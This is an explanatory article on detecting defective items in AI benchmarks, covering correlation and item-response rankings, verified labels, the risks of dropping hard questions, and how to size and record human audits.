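*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) compared many ways of ranking questions. The paper's own statistic, the signed isotonic R², measures how well success on one question predicts success on another, without assuming the relationship is linear. The figures below are the chance that a randomly chosen bad question ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 0.5.

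| Ranking by | GSM8K | Five MMLU subjects | High-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| signed isotonic R² | 0.873 | 0.861 | 0.908 |
| tetrachoric correlation | 0.872 | 0.866 | 0.765 |
| correlation with the rest of the test | 0.870 | 0.871 | 0.789 |
| estimated difficulty | 0.746 | 0.761 | 0.670 |

On the two larger sets, the first three methods perform almost equally well, and a question's correlation with the rest of the test is the easiest to compute. Difficulty alone does worse on all three sets, because hard questions are often sound.

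In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) fit two curves to the results of 114 models on each question. One curve assumes that the strongest models always match the answer key, and the other that they never do. A question is suspicious if the second curve fits better. Among the 200 most suspicious questions from seven benchmarks, 95% had a wrong key. A much simpler rule, counting how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the key, reached 91.5%.

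Both figures may be too high, because GPT-5.4 decided which answer keys were wrong and may share mistakes with the strong models whose disagreement it was assessing.

The advantage of the curves shrinks with fewer models. These are the shares of wrong keys among the 100 most suspicious questions:

| Models | Fitted curves | Disagreement among the ten strongest |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
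| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% (all seven) |

For the correlation method, Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, since models from the same company tend to make the same mistakes. A builder who can run only a few models may as well count disagreements instead.

### What a verified label adds

On an ordinary benchmark, strong models may disagree with the answer key because the key is wrong, the grader rejects correct answers, the question is badly worded, or the models share a mistake. None of the rankings shows which of these causes is responsible, and Hardy and colleagues point this out about their own.

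A verified label rules out a wrong answer key for the symbolic item. The builder can test the grader by giving it correct answers in several formats, such as "7" and "$7.00". If the grader accepts them all, the only remaining possible explanations are bad wording and shared mistakes, and the formula helps distinguish between them.

The musicians puzzle with the misplaced "not" is labeled "unsatisfiable", but suppose several strong models answer "satisfiable" and give the same solution, in which Carol performs rock and nobody performs jazz. A program checks this solution against the four clauses and finds that it breaks only "not C or B". A person then has to read only the sentence for that clause, "If Carol does not perform rock, Bob performs jazz." The wording is at fault because the sentence allows the solution. If the sentence had ruled it out, the models would have been wrong.

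If the label is "satisfiable" but the models answer that the puzzle is impossible, a person can check the solver's solution against each sentence, looking for one that a reader could take to forbid it. For example, a solution in which Alice and Bob both perform jazz conflicts with the exclusive reading of "Either Alice or Bob performs jazz". If there is no such sentence, the story may suggest an extra constraint, or the models may have made a mistake.

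However many models disagree with the label, this check is reject-only: the builder may discard or reword the text but not change the label.

### What the answers can't reveal

A mistake that strong models share can look like a defect in the question. Land and Bikel assumed that the answer keys of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions written by experts, were correct, but their method still flagged six of its 165 questions. Weak models answered these six almost at random, while strong ones tended to choose the same plausible wrong option. Land and Bikel therefore use their ranking to decide which questions to review, not to change keys. Strong models could also share a mistake on long logic puzzles if they stop searching and answer "satisfiable" by default.

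A question that every model fails is obviously suspect, but its correlation with other questions is undefined because its results don't vary. Land and Bikel had to leave out 27 questions on which every model except the specialised reward models disagreed with the key, and inspected them by hand.

No models have answered a new benchmark's questions, so the builder has to pay for a trial run. Later, other people's results can help, but only if they are published question by question, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends. If a benchmark generates fresh questions for every test, few models answer the same question, but the builder can pool answers by template, since a flaw in a template affects every question made from it.

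### Dropping the hardest questions

Deleting every question that strong models fail, without reading them, also removes sound questions and inflates the models' scores. Suppose a strong model fails 70 of 1,000 puzzles, 30 of them defective and 40 sound. Deleting all 70 raises its score from 93% to 100%. Deleting only the 30 defective ones raises it to 95.9%, its real accuracy on the sound puzzles.

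Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, applied such a rule to model-written programming tasks. They discarded the 36.9% of tasks on which GPT-5 failed every test, assuming they were probably ambiguous or incomplete. But the expected outputs came from a majority vote among programs by other models, so GPT-5 may sometimes have been right and the vote wrong. The tasks were for training, where losing some good ones does little harm, but in a benchmark the rule would favor GPT-5 by removing its worst failures.

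Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, cut much less. Their benchmark gives judge models pairs of conversations, one of which contains a planted flaw. The judge has to pick the better conversation, find the flaw and name its type. After testing 21 judges, they rated each pair's difficulty and dropped the hardest 5%, which was 34 pairs. In a hand-checked sample of 120 pairs, 17 were ambiguous or wrongly labeled, and most of those were among the hardest.

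Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the hardest pairs are the best at separating strong judges but also the most likely to be defective. Putting the 34 removed pairs back left the order of the top ten judges unchanged, so removing them did little harm but also little to improve the ranking. With only 34 pairs, it would have been better to read them and keep the sound ones.

### Human audits

People still have to read some questions, including ones that no filter or model has flagged. Wu and colleagues checked 150 random tasks from their training set, judging the task, the solution and the tests separately. They considered 90.0% of the tasks well-defined. The solution was correct in 87.3% of tasks, and the tests' expected outputs were correct in the same percentage.

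In the audit, 94% of the wrong outputs came from tasks that asked for a function without specifying its input and output, which led to tests with an empty expected answer. A simple rule now rejects these tasks.

In *PlanningBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had twenty annotators review generated planning problems, such as production schedules. In the batch they audited, 86.15% of the problems needed minor changes or none. The other 13.85% needed corrections to the source information, such as adding a missing rule. The annotators discarded no problems.

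The defect rate in the sense used here could be higher than 13.85%, because the minor changes included wording edits, and some of those may have removed a real ambiguity.

### How many questions to read

Small audits leave a wide range of possible defect rates. SATBench's three errors in a sample of 100, for example, give a 95% interval of 0.6% to 8.5%. If the true rate were 0.6%, a sample of that size would contain three or more errors only about 2.5% of the time, and at 8.5% it would contain three or fewer about as rarely.

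Finding no defects in a sample of questions doesn't prove that the full set has none. If a share *p* of the questions is defective, the chance that *n* random questions are all sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a clean sample of *n* questions rules out defect rates above roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For instance, a check of 150 ClaimDB claims found no wrong labels, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 2%.

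| Questions read | 95% interval if 3% are defective | Upper limit if none are defective |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% to 8.5% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.4% to 5.6% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% to 4.3% | 0.3% |

Showing that fewer than 1% of questions are defective takes a sample of about 300 with no defects. Even if the true rate were 0.5%, a sample of that size would have no defects only 22% of the time. Auditors would also have to read more than 160,000 words to check 300 puzzles of SATBench's average length.

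These calculations need a random sample. The 84% from the correlation method applies only to the 50 most suspicious questions. To estimate the overall rate, the builder can combine both kinds of sample. Suppose experts find 42 defects in the 50 most suspicious of 1,000 questions, and 2 in a random 100 of the other 950. That suggests about 19 defects among the 950, or 61 in total. But finding 2 in 100 is compatible with a defect rate anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, so the total could be anywhere from 44 to 109.

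### What auditors should record

For each question, the order in which the auditor receives the information matters:

1. The auditor reads only the text, answers it, and writes down any phrase with more than one reasonable meaning. If the puzzle is too long to solve by hand, restating each condition will do.
2. The auditor then sees the formula and decides whether each sentence can reasonably mean what its clause does. This gives the verdict on faithfulness.
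3. A solver works out whether the meanings from step 1 lead to different answers. This gives the verdict on clarity.
4. Only now does the auditor see the verified label and explain any disagreement with it.

The label comes last because an auditor, like a judge model, may otherwise settle on whichever reading produces it.

Verdicts on faithfulness and clarity should stay separate because the two kinds of error need different fixes. "Either Alice or Bob performs jazz" may only need "or both" added, whereas a misplaced "not" means that the renderer got the logic wrong and may have done so elsewhere.

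At least two people should judge each question independently, and the builder should report how often they disagreed before discussing it, as Brunello and colleagues did for FOLIO. MeditronFO's medical questions had only one auditor, so nobody can tell how many of the rejections a second auditor would have agreed with.

As in a test of a judge model, the sample should also include some questions that the filters rejected, and the auditors should not know which ones were rejected.
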